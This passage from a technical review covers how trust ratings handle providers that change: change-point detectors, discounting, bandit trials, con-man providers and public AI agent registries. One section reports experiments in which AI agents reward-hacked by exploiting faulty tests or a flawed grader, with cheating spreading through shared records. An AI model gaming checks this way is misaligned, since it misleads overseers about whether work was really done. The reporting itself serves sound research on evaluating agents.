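| 3 bad | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 4 bad | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 5 bad | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The two ratings start equal, but two failures bring the first below 0.50. The evaluator also keeps all the earlier evidence. If a success follows the first failure, the probability of no break rises again, from 0.52 to 0.61, and the rating rises from 0.68 to 0.77.

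A long good record helps this evaluator notice a sudden drop in performance sooner, whereas under trust in history it slowed detection. After 100 straight successes, a failure is 51 times as probable under an empty record as under the old one. After 80 successes and 20 failures, it is only 2.4 times as probable, because that provider was already failing occasionally.

The number of possible lengths grows with every outcome, and so does the computation. Adams and MacKay suggested dropping the least likely lengths once their combined probability is below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. They demonstrated the method on measurements from a drilled well, daily share returns and the dates of mining disasters, but did not compare it with other methods. They set the average stable period by hand in all three cases, at 250 measurements, 250 trading days and 1,000 weeks respectively.

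### Learning how often breaks occur

The evaluator can treat h as another unknown, as Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010) propose in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*. If it could see the breaks, it would estimate h by counting them. With no initial preference for any value of h, Laplace's formula gives (a + 1)/(n + 2), where a is the number of breaks and n is the number of outcomes, so two breaks in 98 outcomes give 0.03 and none give 0.01. Since it can't see the breaks, it keeps a probability for each combination of a stable length and a number of past breaks. In steps 3 and 4, it uses a separate estimate of h for each combination. The number of combinations grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes, so pruning matters more than when h is known.

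*Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) compares an observer that learns the rate in this way with observers that assume a fixed one. When the true rate was 0.05, the fixed-rate observers did best if they assumed that rate, but a designer would seldom know the true rate. One provider's record seldom contains enough sudden changes to estimate h accurately, and the same is true of the switch probabilities in a hidden Markov model. Pooling records therefore helps if all the providers change equally often.

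### Cutting off the old part of the record

Methods built for trust ratings have mostly taken a blunter approach, in which a statistical test decides whether to discard old evidence. Player and Griffiths, in *Addressing Concept Drift in Reputation Assessment*, use an existing algorithm called AdWin. The evaluator keeps a window of outcomes and, after each new one, tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two success rates differ by more than a set margin, it discards the older part. For parts of n₀ and n₁ outcomes, with n outcomes in all, the margin is

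√( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)/2 × ln(4n/δ) )

where δ controls how readily the test finds a change. Player and Griffiths use δ = 0.2.

By this formula, an evaluator that has seen 50 straight successes discards the older outcomes after four straight failures. The formula is much less sensitive to partial changes. For the provider that delivered 40 good outcomes in 50 and then 25 in 50, the success rate drops by 0.30, which is less than the margin of 0.39, so the evaluator keeps the whole record. More outcomes at the new rate would not help, because with only 50 old outcomes the margin never falls below about 0.32. Player and Griffiths ease this shortage of outcomes by pooling those from providers that look alike, on the assumption that they behave alike. They train a decision tree to group providers by their visible features.

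The simulation had 20 evaluators and 500 providers of five types, whose success rates drifted, jumped or did both. Evaluators with the adaptive window chose better providers on average than those with fixed windows of 50, 100 or 200 outcomes. The paper acknowledges that the method has to collect outdated evidence before it can detect a change. The tree also failed to separate all five types, which made changes that affected only one type harder to detect.

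RaPTaR, the successor that Player and Griffiths (2020), in *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour*, describe, assumes that the groups are known. It replaces the margin with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of outcomes in the two parts. The evaluator tries the most recent split first, so that it keeps only the freshest evidence. It also remembers each past pattern of behaviour, how long it lasted and what followed. From these it predicts a success rate a for the group, and uses it in place of the neutral 0.5 in the beta rule:

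rating = (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2)

Just after a cut, when r and s are small, the rating depends mostly on this prediction. If a group alternates between a few familiar patterns, the evaluator can anticipate the next one.

Player and Griffiths compared RaPTaR with windows of 50 and 100 outcomes and with discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. In a fully connected network of 20 agents using the beta rule, the average outcome was 0.599 with RaPTaR's best setting, 0.578 with the best discount factor and 0.564 with the best window. They reported an overall gain of 2 to 5%. By their figures, the gain over the best fixed rule in each network ranged from about 1.5% to nearly 8%.

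When evaluators used TRAVOS, a discount factor of 0.9 did as well as RaPTaR. RaPTaR's gains were also smaller when changes in behaviour followed no repeating pattern. No method could detect improvements in other providers when evaluators used only their current favourite.

It is also unclear what produced the gain. Player and Griffiths describe RaPTaR as insensitive to α, the test's threshold, and its best results came at α of 0.7 to 0.8. At α = 0.8, a single test can detect a change in up to 80% of cases where nothing has changed, and the evaluator runs many tests, so it must have been discarding evidence almost constantly. The lowest discount factor they tried, 0.9, was also the best in seven of the eight networks with the beta rule, so a still lower one might have closed part of the gap.

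### Keeping the old record as a separate epoch

Ruohomaa, Hankalahti and Kutvonen, in *Detecting and reacting to changes in reputation flows*, object to discarding any evidence, because a provider with a discounted record can hide an old offence behind many cheap, honest transactions. They divide the record into "reputation epochs", periods of consistent behaviour with separate counts, and weight earlier epochs differently depending on the decision being made. A provider with many short epochs is visibly unreliable, even if its latest one looks good.

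They propose three rules for starting a new epoch:

- **Load balancing** stores the first ten outcomes of an epoch, then updates that window. Once it is full, any outcome of a kind not in it starts a new epoch.
- **Oscillation detection** labels each epoch good or bad, and the first contrary outcome ends it.
- **Conservative oscillation detection** waits until contrary outcomes lead by five, or outnumber the others over ten outcomes.

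The tests consist of four short sequences that Ruohomaa and colleagues wrote by hand. The baseline adds up all outcomes and gives failures three times the weight of successes. When a provider turned from good to bad halfway through 100 rounds, the first two rules reacted at once, the conservative one after five failures, and the baseline after 17. With noisy outcomes, the fast rules kept starting new epochs, and load balancing once wiped out a bad score just as the provider was getting worse. The tests calculated scores from the current epoch only, so they don't show how best to weigh older epochs.

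### Dropping the provider altogether

An evaluator with several providers to choose from may only need to know when to leave one. Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees*, add the Page–Hinkley test, an old method from signal processing, to plain counting. After each outcome, coded 1 or 0, the evaluator adds the following to a running total:

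outcome − average outcome so far + 0.05

The total rises slowly while the provider is steady and falls when the provider does worse than its own average. Once the total is more than 12 below its highest point, the evaluator stops using that provider. It reconsiders excluded providers only if no others are left.

In the simulations, one evaluator chose among ten providers, of which 20, 40, 60 or 80% switched between a good success rate (0.7 to 0.9) and a bad one (0.1 to 0.3). After 100 trial interactions with randomly chosen providers, the evaluator always used the highest-rated one until it had 500 successes. The table shows the share of interactions that failed when 80% of providers were changeable, averaged over 100 runs. For RaPTaR, it shows the best result from three settings.

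| Behaviour of changeable providers | Plain counting | λ = 0.8 | Hidden Markov model | RaPTaR | Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.383 | 0.325 | 0.358 | 0.351 | 0.321 |
| The best ones turn bad | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Good, bad, good again | 0.232 | 0.215 | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.237 |
| Regular alternation | 0.318 | 0.322 | 0.332 | 0.338 | 0.319 |
| Random at each interaction | 0.306 | 0.327 | 0.318 | 0.347 | 0.306 |

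Across the 20 combinations of behaviour and share, the Page–Hinkley version failed significantly less often than plain counting in 9, the discounted ratings in 13, the hidden Markov model in 10 and RaPTaR in 18. It lost once, to discounting, when 80% of providers turned bad and later recovered. By then it had excluded providers that were worth using again. The other comparisons were ties.

The method's ratings were closer to the true success rates than those from plain counting in eight combinations and further away in seven, because it stops updating the rating of a provider it has dropped. Parhizkar and colleagues also warn that it may drop a provider that has become worse but is still the best available.

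The comparison favours change detection less than the number of wins suggests. The only discount factor tested was 0.8, which limits the evidence to the equivalent of at most five outcomes, and many of change detection's wins over it were narrow. The hidden Markov model was fitted to about ten trial outcomes per provider, though fitting one properly can take hundreds. Parhizkar and colleagues still show that a complicated model can do worse than a simple one when evidence is scarce. Earlier tests that favoured hidden Markov models used a single provider, so the evaluator never missed evidence by choosing another.

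### False alarms and delay

*A novel changepoint detection algorithm* (2008) describes the usual way to judge a detector, which is to fix the acceptable chance of a false alarm and then minimise the average delay in detection. None of the trust studies compares detectors this way, but the formulas allow a rough comparison for a provider that succeeds 50 times in a row and then fails every time. Because the method of Adams and MacKay raises no alarm, the table gives the number of failures before its rating falls below 0.50.

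| Method | Settings | Failures before it reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and MacKay's method | h = 0.01, no preference among new success rates | 2 |
| AdWin | δ = 0.2 | 4 |
| Conservative epochs | Lead of 5, or majority of 10 | 5 |
| Page–Hinkley | Tolerance 0.05, threshold 12 | 15 |

The slower detectors raise fewer false alarms. For a provider with a steady rate of 0.80, oscillation detection changes epoch at almost a third of outcomes, while the conservative version wrongly ends a good epoch about once in 540 outcomes. By a standard approximation, the Page–Hinkley test drops such a provider only once in tens of thousands of outcomes.

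If the rate falls to 0.50, the conservative rule takes about 19 outcomes on average to react. It then keeps switching between its two labels, because neither fits a provider that fails half the time. In the Page–Hinkley test, each outcome after the fall lowers the total by about 0.25 on average, so the total takes around 48 outcomes to fall by the required 12. With a short history it takes longer, because the new outcomes also lower the average.

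The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which the record doesn't show. Dropping a good provider does little harm if another is nearly as good, but missing a collapse does a lot if the task is important. Parhizkar and colleagues chose the threshold of 12 by trying values on the first kind of behaviour in their table, then used it for all five.

According to *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023), earlier work on the Bayesian method seldom analysed false alarms or detection delay, but a version that restarts after each detection has proven limits on both. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends those limits to other kinds of observation. These results can narrow the choice of parameter, but the designer still has to pick one that satisfies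 the conditions for both limits.

### When AI agents change abruptly

An agent's behaviour can change suddenly when its operator replaces the underlying language model. If the operator announces the replacement, the evaluator knows when it happened and only has to work out whether it changed the agent's behaviour. Adams and MacKay's method can take the announcement into account. If a break is certain, the evaluator moves all the probability to run length zero. If a break is only likely, it moves part of the probability there, which amounts to raising h for a single step.

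A partial reset makes sense because the new model may run with the same instructions, tools and supervision as the old one. Suppose the evaluator holds a record of (90, 10) and assigns a 50% probability that the new model behaves differently. The table compares a partial reset with three simpler policies, using Laplace's formula and ignoring further breaks.

| Policy | Rating at the announcement | After three successes | After three failures |
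|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole record | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Keep a tenth of it | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Discard it | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Even odds of a break | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

If the evaluator starts with even odds that the old record still applies, it recovers most of the record's value when the new model performs well and abandons the record within three outcomes when it doesn't. Keeping a tenth of the old record is safe if the new model performs well, but slow to adjust if it performs badly.

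Replacing the model that runs an agent could make a long record of the agent's behaviour nearly useless, because models can behave very differently in the same role. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only with a forbidden trick. When agents could see that one teammate had cheated successfully, 96% of those running gpt-5.6-luna cheated, as did 86% with gpt-4.1 and 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

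An agent's behaviour can also change this abruptly while its model stays the same. In Vaid's main experiments, the weights were fixed and every agent had instructions not to cheat. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 4% among agents that saw only honest work in the record and 94% among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted.

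A change detector could easily miss this. The automatic check accepts code that passes the visible tests, so it rejects honest solutions and accepts the cheats. An evaluator that counts accepted work as a good outcome would even mistake the cheating for an improvement. It needs an independent check, such as the hidden tests that Vaid recommends. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, nearly all of them after it had been marked as rejected. The evaluator would do better to watch the shared record as well, and raise h for every agent that can see a cheat as soon as one appears.

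Several agents may change for the same reason, which favours pooling their outcomes, as RaPTaR does, but pooling can also penalise agents that behaved well. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Import AI (2026) reports that the exploit spread through their shared library within 27 minutes, and the group "solved" the remaining 34. Only 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). A pooled rating would have lowered trust in the agents that reported the cheating as well as those that cheated.

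Such a change may not outlast the conversation in which it happened. When Vaid's agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The record from before the change would have been the better guide to that fresh agent. In such cases, an evaluator should therefore store the old record as an earlier epoch instead of discarding it, and return to it when a new conversation begins.

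## When either side's choices shape the evidence

Every method described so far takes the outcomes as given and calculates how much weight to give each. But an evaluator sees outcomes only from the providers it chooses to use, and a provider that understands the rating rule can choose when to fail. Either choice can mislead the evaluator, even if its discount factor is otherwise well set.

### Why a bad rating can last for ever

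Suppose an evaluator uses only providers that Laplace's formula rates at 0.50 or higher. A newcomer starts at exactly 0.50, so it gets a trial. If the first outcome is bad, its rating falls to 0.33. The evaluator then never uses it again, so no later outcome can correct the rating.

A provider that starts well can suffer the same fate later, because its rating drops below 0.50 as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. Let x be its true success rate and u the chance that this ever happens. Either the first outcome is bad, or it is good and the record must then fall by two steps, each with chance u. So

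u = (1 − x) + x × u²

When the success rate is above 0.50, the solution u = (1 − x)/x applies. The evaluator will therefore permanently exclude 25% of providers with a success rate of 0.80 and 11% of those with a rate of 0.90, even though both rates are well above its threshold.

The errors that persist are underestimates. An evaluator that overrates a provider keeps using it and corrects the mistake as it sees more outcomes. If it underrates a provider badly enough, it stops using that provider and so never sees the outcomes that would correct the mistake.

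Discounting makes this worse. With λ = 0.5, the latest failure always outweighs all earlier successes, so one failure excludes any provider, and a provider with a success rate of 0.80 lasts five outcomes on average. With λ = 0.9, seven failures in a row are always enough to exclude a provider, and fewer are enough if its record is already mixed. Any λ below 1 limits the total weight of past successes, so every provider with a nonzero failure rate eventually has a run of failures long enough to exclude it. The evaluator here forgets only the successes of providers it is still using, so forgetting doesn't give excluded providers the second chance that people often cite in its defense.

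Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, found the same trap in a model by Sandip Sen, in which agents trade favours and keep a running balance for each partner. In some settings, agents refused to deal with a partner whose balance was too low, so the balance never changed.

### Occasional trials

The remedy is to use excluded providers now and then. How often depends on what a trial costs and how likely the provider is to have improved. Suppose the evaluator's favourite succeeds 80% of the time and an excluded provider 20%, but about once in 1,000 tasks the excluded one improves to 95%. A trial of the bad provider costs 0.60 of a success on average. An improvement that goes unnoticed costs 0.15 per task, and it goes unnoticed for half the interval between trials on average. With T tasks between trials, the loss per task is

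0.60/T + (0.15 × T/2)/1,000

which is smallest at T = 89. If improvements came four times as often, the best interval would be half as long. This assumes that a single trial reveals an improvement. In practice it takes several, and the evaluator doesn't know how often providers improve.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines, or one-armed bandits: a gambler chooses among several machines and learns only about the one just played. A popular family of solutions adds a bonus to each provider's rating, which is larger the less evidence there is, and picks the provider with the highest total. The discounted version uses

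r/(r + s) + √(2 ln n / N)

where N is the discounted amount of evidence about this provider and n is the total for all providers. Every provider's counts shrink with every task, including those of idle providers. The ratio r/(r + s) of an idle provider stays the same, but its bonus grows until the evaluator tries it again.

With the two providers above and λ = 0.99, this rule ends up giving the bad provider 11% of the tasks. With λ = 0.999, it gives it 2.7%. The evaluator notices a recovery sooner with the first setting, but while the provider stays bad it loses 0.065 successes per task, compared with 0.016 with the second. The sliding-window version counts only the last W tasks. A provider with no tasks in the window gets an unlimited bonus, so the evaluator tries every provider at least about once per window.

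Garivier and Moulines (2011) analysed both versions in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they recommend

λ = 1 − ¼√(number of changes / number of tasks)

For 10,000 tasks and four changes, that gives a discount factor of 0.995. They also prove that no rule can do very well in both calm and changing markets. A rule that loses less by trying other providers when nothing changes must lose more when an unused provider improves, because the agent takes longer to notice.

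Their formula needs the number of changes in advance, so the designer must again guess λ. Two later methods avoid this. Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm with an Unknown Number of Distribution Changes*, present a method that drops providers that have proved worse but keeps testing them at random, with test runs of different lengths to catch changes of different sizes. When a test finds a change, the method starts over. Its guaranteed loss grows almost as slowly as it would if the number of changes were given in advance. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, divide time into blocks and use a second bandit method to choose the window length for each block. This resembles mixing several values of λ, except that the evaluator sees only the results of the window it used.

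Trials are hard to justify when a failure would do serious harm. An evaluator can run them on small tasks instead, but that works only if the provider behaves the same way on large ones. Hazard and Singh describe an attack in which a seller is honest about cheap goods and cheats on expensive ones.

### Providers that build up trust and spend it

Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, drop the assumption that providers ignore rewards and punishments. They study a "con-man", an agent that cooperates several times, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. For example, a miller sells flour to a baker who orders 50 kg a day. After ten good deliveries, the baker doubles the order, the miller charges full price for bad flour, and the baker goes back to ordering 50 kg. After ten more good deliveries, the baker doubles the order again and the miller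 cheats again.

A second paper, *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, by Salehi-Abari and White, proves how easily a provider can do this under five trust models. The provider fails whenever its rating reaches a chosen target, then behaves well until the rating returns to that target. A model is vulnerable if there is a limit to how many good outcomes the provider needs to restore its rating after each failure.

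Four of the five models are vulnerable, whatever their settings. The proofs for FIRE and an early model by Yu and Singh assume that the provider knows the settings. The provider doesn't need to know anything to exploit the beta model or Regret, a trust model that weights ratings by recency without any adjustable constant. Under the beta model, the provider needs 0.90/0.10 = 9 good outcomes after each bad one to return to a rating of 0.90.

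In Yu and Singh's model, trust runs from −1 to 1. For a well-rated provider, each success multiplies the remaining distance to full trust by 1 − α, and each failure divides it by 1 + β, where α is positive and β negative. The number of successes that cancel one failure is therefore

ln(1 + β) / ln(1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and β = −0.5, a failure counts ten times as heavily as a success, yet 14 successes are enough to make up for it.

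FIRE discounts old ratings exponentially, so its result applies to any evaluator with a fixed λ and a long record. If the rating r/(r + s) stands at the target p, a failure lowers it to λp, and the number of good outcomes needed to return is

ln((1 − p)/(1 − λp)) / ln λ

| λ | Rating just after a failure | Good outcomes needed to return to 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 6.1 |
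| 0.99 | 0.89 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9 |

With a shorter memory, the rating falls further after a failure but takes fewer good outcomes to restore. At λ = 0.5, a provider needs only three, so it can fail a quarter of the time and still have a rating above 0.90 just before each failure. No value of λ requires more than nine, so a provider that doesn't know FIRE's setting can behave well nine times and be sure its rating has recovered. Keeping the setting secret therefore protects FIRE less than the classification suggests.

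Plain counting correctly rates a provider that fails once in ten outcomes at 0.90. The provider can still do harm by saving its failures for the largest orders, as the miller did. A change detector doesn't help, because a regular cycle has the same success rate over any long stretch. The evaluator would have to weight outcomes by value or keep separate records for small and large tasks.

### A model that remembers failures

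Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, starts from Yu and Singh's and changes both settings at every failure. Trust then falls further with each failure and recovers more slowly afterwards:

new α = α × (1 − |β|)

new β = β − g × (1 + β)

where g is a constant between 0 and 1. They prove that the number of good outcomes needed rises with every cycle and has no limit. The table gives the numbers for a starting α of 0.1, a starting β of −0.2 and g = 0.1. Under Yu and Singh's model with the same starting values, the number would be 3 every time.

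| Failure | Good outcomes needed to recover |
|---|---|
| First | 4 |
| Second | 8 |
| Third | 15 |
| Fourth | 30 |
| Fifth | 66 |
| Tenth | about 13,600 |

This stops the con-man, but it also ruins the ratings of honest providers that sometimes fail. A provider with a steady success rate of 0.95 averages 19 good outcomes between failures. From the fourth failure on, those are too few to offset each failure, so its rating falls permanently. AER in this form is close to a lifetime limit on failures, which suits deliberate fraud but not ordinary error. It also gives a repaired provider almost no chance to regain its rating.

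The version in the first paper is milder, because good outcomes gradually restore α to its starting value. The proof doesn't cover that step.

### Rating a provider that plans ahead

Unlike the con-man, who follows a fixed pattern, Hazard and Singh's provider searches all its possible sequences of actions for the most profitable one. In each round, the provider decides whether to do the evaluator a favour at some cost to itself, and the evaluator then rewards it according to its updated rating. Providers differ in patience, meaning how much a unit of income one round later is worth to them today. In most tests, patience ranged from 0 to 0.8.

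A good rating system should give better long-run ratings to providers that are patient, since an evaluator gains more from dealing with them. Ratings should also approach their long-run values quickly, and those values should not depend on where the provider started.

The beta model failed the first requirement when the reward was proportional to the rating. Every provider used up its reputation without doing any favours, and its rating fell towards the minimum however patient it was.

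Suppose a provider has five good and five bad past outcomes, a favour costs it 10, the maximum reward is 18 and its patience is 0.8. In the version of the beta model that Hazard and Singh used, doing the favour gives the provider a rating of 0.50, and refusing gives it 0.42. This gap shrinks as later outcomes arrive, so the favour earns the provider only about 6 over all future rounds, which is less than it cost. With a hundred past outcomes, the favour would earn less than 1.

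Providers who were more patient did earn better ratings when the reward was proportional to the square root of the rating. So the same rule for updating trust can encourage or discourage good behaviour, depending on how evaluators act on the rating.

Wang and Singh's certainty model failed two of the requirements. Providers rated below a critical value had no reason to change their rating, and those above it always behaved well, so the long-run rating depended on what the evaluator believed at the start. Hazard and Singh list TRAVOS as rewarding patience in their table, but they report in the text that every provider ended up with the same rating.

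A model that estimates the provider's patience directly performed best. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.02, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for the beta model. Hazard had helped develop the patience model, which was designed for this kind of exchange. Hazard and Singh note that it adapts less easily to a continuous range of behaviour.

### Which λ deters best

The same reasoning shows how λ affects the incentive to behave well. Suppose the evaluator pays in proportion to r/(r + s), with a maximum payment of b, and the record has reached its ceiling. A failure lowers the rating by 1 − λ compared with a success. The effect shrinks by a factor of λ each round, and a provider with patience δ also values each later payment less. The total loss from one failure is

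b × (1 − λ)(1 + δλ + (δλ)² + …) = b × (1 − λ)/(1 − δλ)

The provider behaves well if this loss exceeds the cost of behaving well. The table gives the loss as a multiple of b. The last two columns assume that the provider had a perfect record before it failed and that payment is proportional to the square of the rating, as when buyers strongly prefer the top-rated providers.

| λ | Proportional, δ = 0.9 | Proportional, δ = 0.99 | Squared, δ = 0.9 | Squared, δ = 0.99 |
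|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

With proportional payments, a shorter memory always deters bad behaviour better, though the difference is small for very patient providers. If good behaviour costs 10 and the maximum payment is 18, a provider with a patience of 0.9 behaves well only if λ is below about 0.89. With squared payments, a memory of intermediate length deters best, with λ at about 0.6 for the less patient provider and 0.8 for the more patient one. A longer memory helps up to that point because it spreads the penalty over many rounds of slightly imperfect ratings, and buyers cut payments sharply for even small shortfalls from a perfect rating.

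Economists have reached similarly mixed conclusions. Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, studied sellers who may misdescribe their goods and whose score is an average over a window of past sales. Longer windows tended to make patient sellers more truthful but higher-quality sellers less so. Dellarocas (2005), in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, found that the highest level of cooperation a market can reach is limited by the chance that a seller who made an effort gets a bad rating anyway, not by how much history a seller's profile covers.

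These results seem to conflict with the con-man analysis, in which a short memory reduced the penalty for cheating. In the table above, the provider loses income as soon as its rating falls, but in the con-man analysis the penalty depends only on how long the rating takes to return to its target. If an evaluator keeps buying on the same terms while the rating recovers, a deep but brief fall does not deter cheating.

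So the λ that predicts best is generally not the one that deters best. The best λ for prediction depends on how fast the provider changes compared with the noise in its outcomes, while the best λ for deterrence depends on the provider's patience, its costs and how its payments depend on its ratings. The two values differ most for a provider that has always been steady, because λ = 1 predicts best there but leaves the provider almost nothing to lose from its next failure.

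An evaluator that learns λ from the record can therefore weaken its own deterrent. If the threat of a lower rating keeps a provider honest, the provider's record looks steady, and the evaluator raises λ. For example, suppose the evaluator pays in proportion to its rating. Under trust in history, a provider with fifty perfect batches would lose only 2% of its next payment for failing fifty times in a row. The evaluator can avoid this by using λ only for prediction and penalizing failure separately, such as through a deposit that the provider forfeits.

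### Public registries of AI agents

An evaluator with little experience of its own may turn to public ratings. The largest open source of these for AI agents is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains (public ledgers that no single operator controls). *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries, for agents' identities, feedback about them, and independent checks of their work. The first two went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

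A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, limited scores to whole numbers from 0 to 100 and let clients rate an agent only with its signed permission. It warned that fake accounts could still inflate ratings. The registry that went live has neither rule. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that each entry holds a number of almost any size and two free-form labels for what the number measures, and that anyone except the agent's owner or operator can add one. An optional file can link the entry to a payment or a task, but the registry doesn't check it.

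Raters can use the same label with different scales. Under the label "review", some raters on Ethereum score from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a 4 may mean excellent or terrible. Others use the number for an agent's revenue in dollars. An evaluator has to resolve these differences before it can turn the entries into good and bad outcomes.

The registry's summary function returns a plain average of the selected ratings, which amounts to λ = 1 with no limit on any single rating, so one extreme rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0. Capping each rating at 100 would offer limited protection because most agents have so few ratings. Among ratings that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needs only one more perfect score to reach an average of 90.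 On the Base blockchain, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70.

Xiong and colleagues collected all ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Ratings with no link to a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
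| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

They flagged raters whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. This suggests coordination without proving it, since unrelated people can also draw funds from the same place. But flagged groups often gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

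The number of ratings has grown since, but there are still few raters. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), in an updated version, reports 505,567 ratings from 21,872 addresses across 16 blockchains as of 1 September 2026. On BNB Smart Chain, 108 addresses had written all 29,626 ratings, and on Gnosis a single address had written every rating.

These records contain too few ratings for most of the methods described earlier. Two good ratings, the average number on Ethereum, give a certainty of 0.50 by Jøsang's formula and 0.38 by Wang and Singh's, even if both are honest. Two outcomes are also too few to estimate how fast an agent changes. Nor can an evaluator easily learn which raters to believe, because it has to compare their reports with its own experience of the same agents. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents. Of 197 raters,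 only 13 had rated more than one agent. One address had written 645 of the 980 ratings, nearly all of them labelled as checks of liveness or trust, which Liu attributes to automated monitoring. Such checks can be accurate without measuring the quality of an agent's work.

Giving less weight to reports from unknown raters offers limited protection, because many new accounts together still influence the result and cost little to use. On Base, the fees for a hundred ratings total about 27 cents.

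An agent's identity in these registries is a token that its owner can sell, and its ratings go with it. Unlike most rating systems, the registries make each transfer public, so an evaluator can treat it as a possible change point and partly reset the agent's record. However, most transfers so far are probably not sales. Liu counted 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents, over four fifths of them within about a day and a half of the launch, and Xiong and colleagues found platforms that register agents in bulk and then hand them out.

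Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, a cap on each rater's influence, and proof of a real transaction. They also want changing a score to cost more when more money depends on it. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents a separate platform, Cairn, which asks agents to support their ratings with evidence. Cairn combines the ratings using a beta model that gives them less weight as they age, and Chard tested it in simulations with lying and colluding raters.

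Another approach uses payments instead of ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses 66 million payments between buyers and AI services, worth $6.1 million. It scores a provider by the chains of payments that connect it to services the buyer already trusts, so fake accounts gain little by paying one another. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the scores cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. However, a payment shows only that someone bought the service, not whether it worked. Because the average payment is about nine cents, a provider could also build up a long history cheaply before cheating on a large order.
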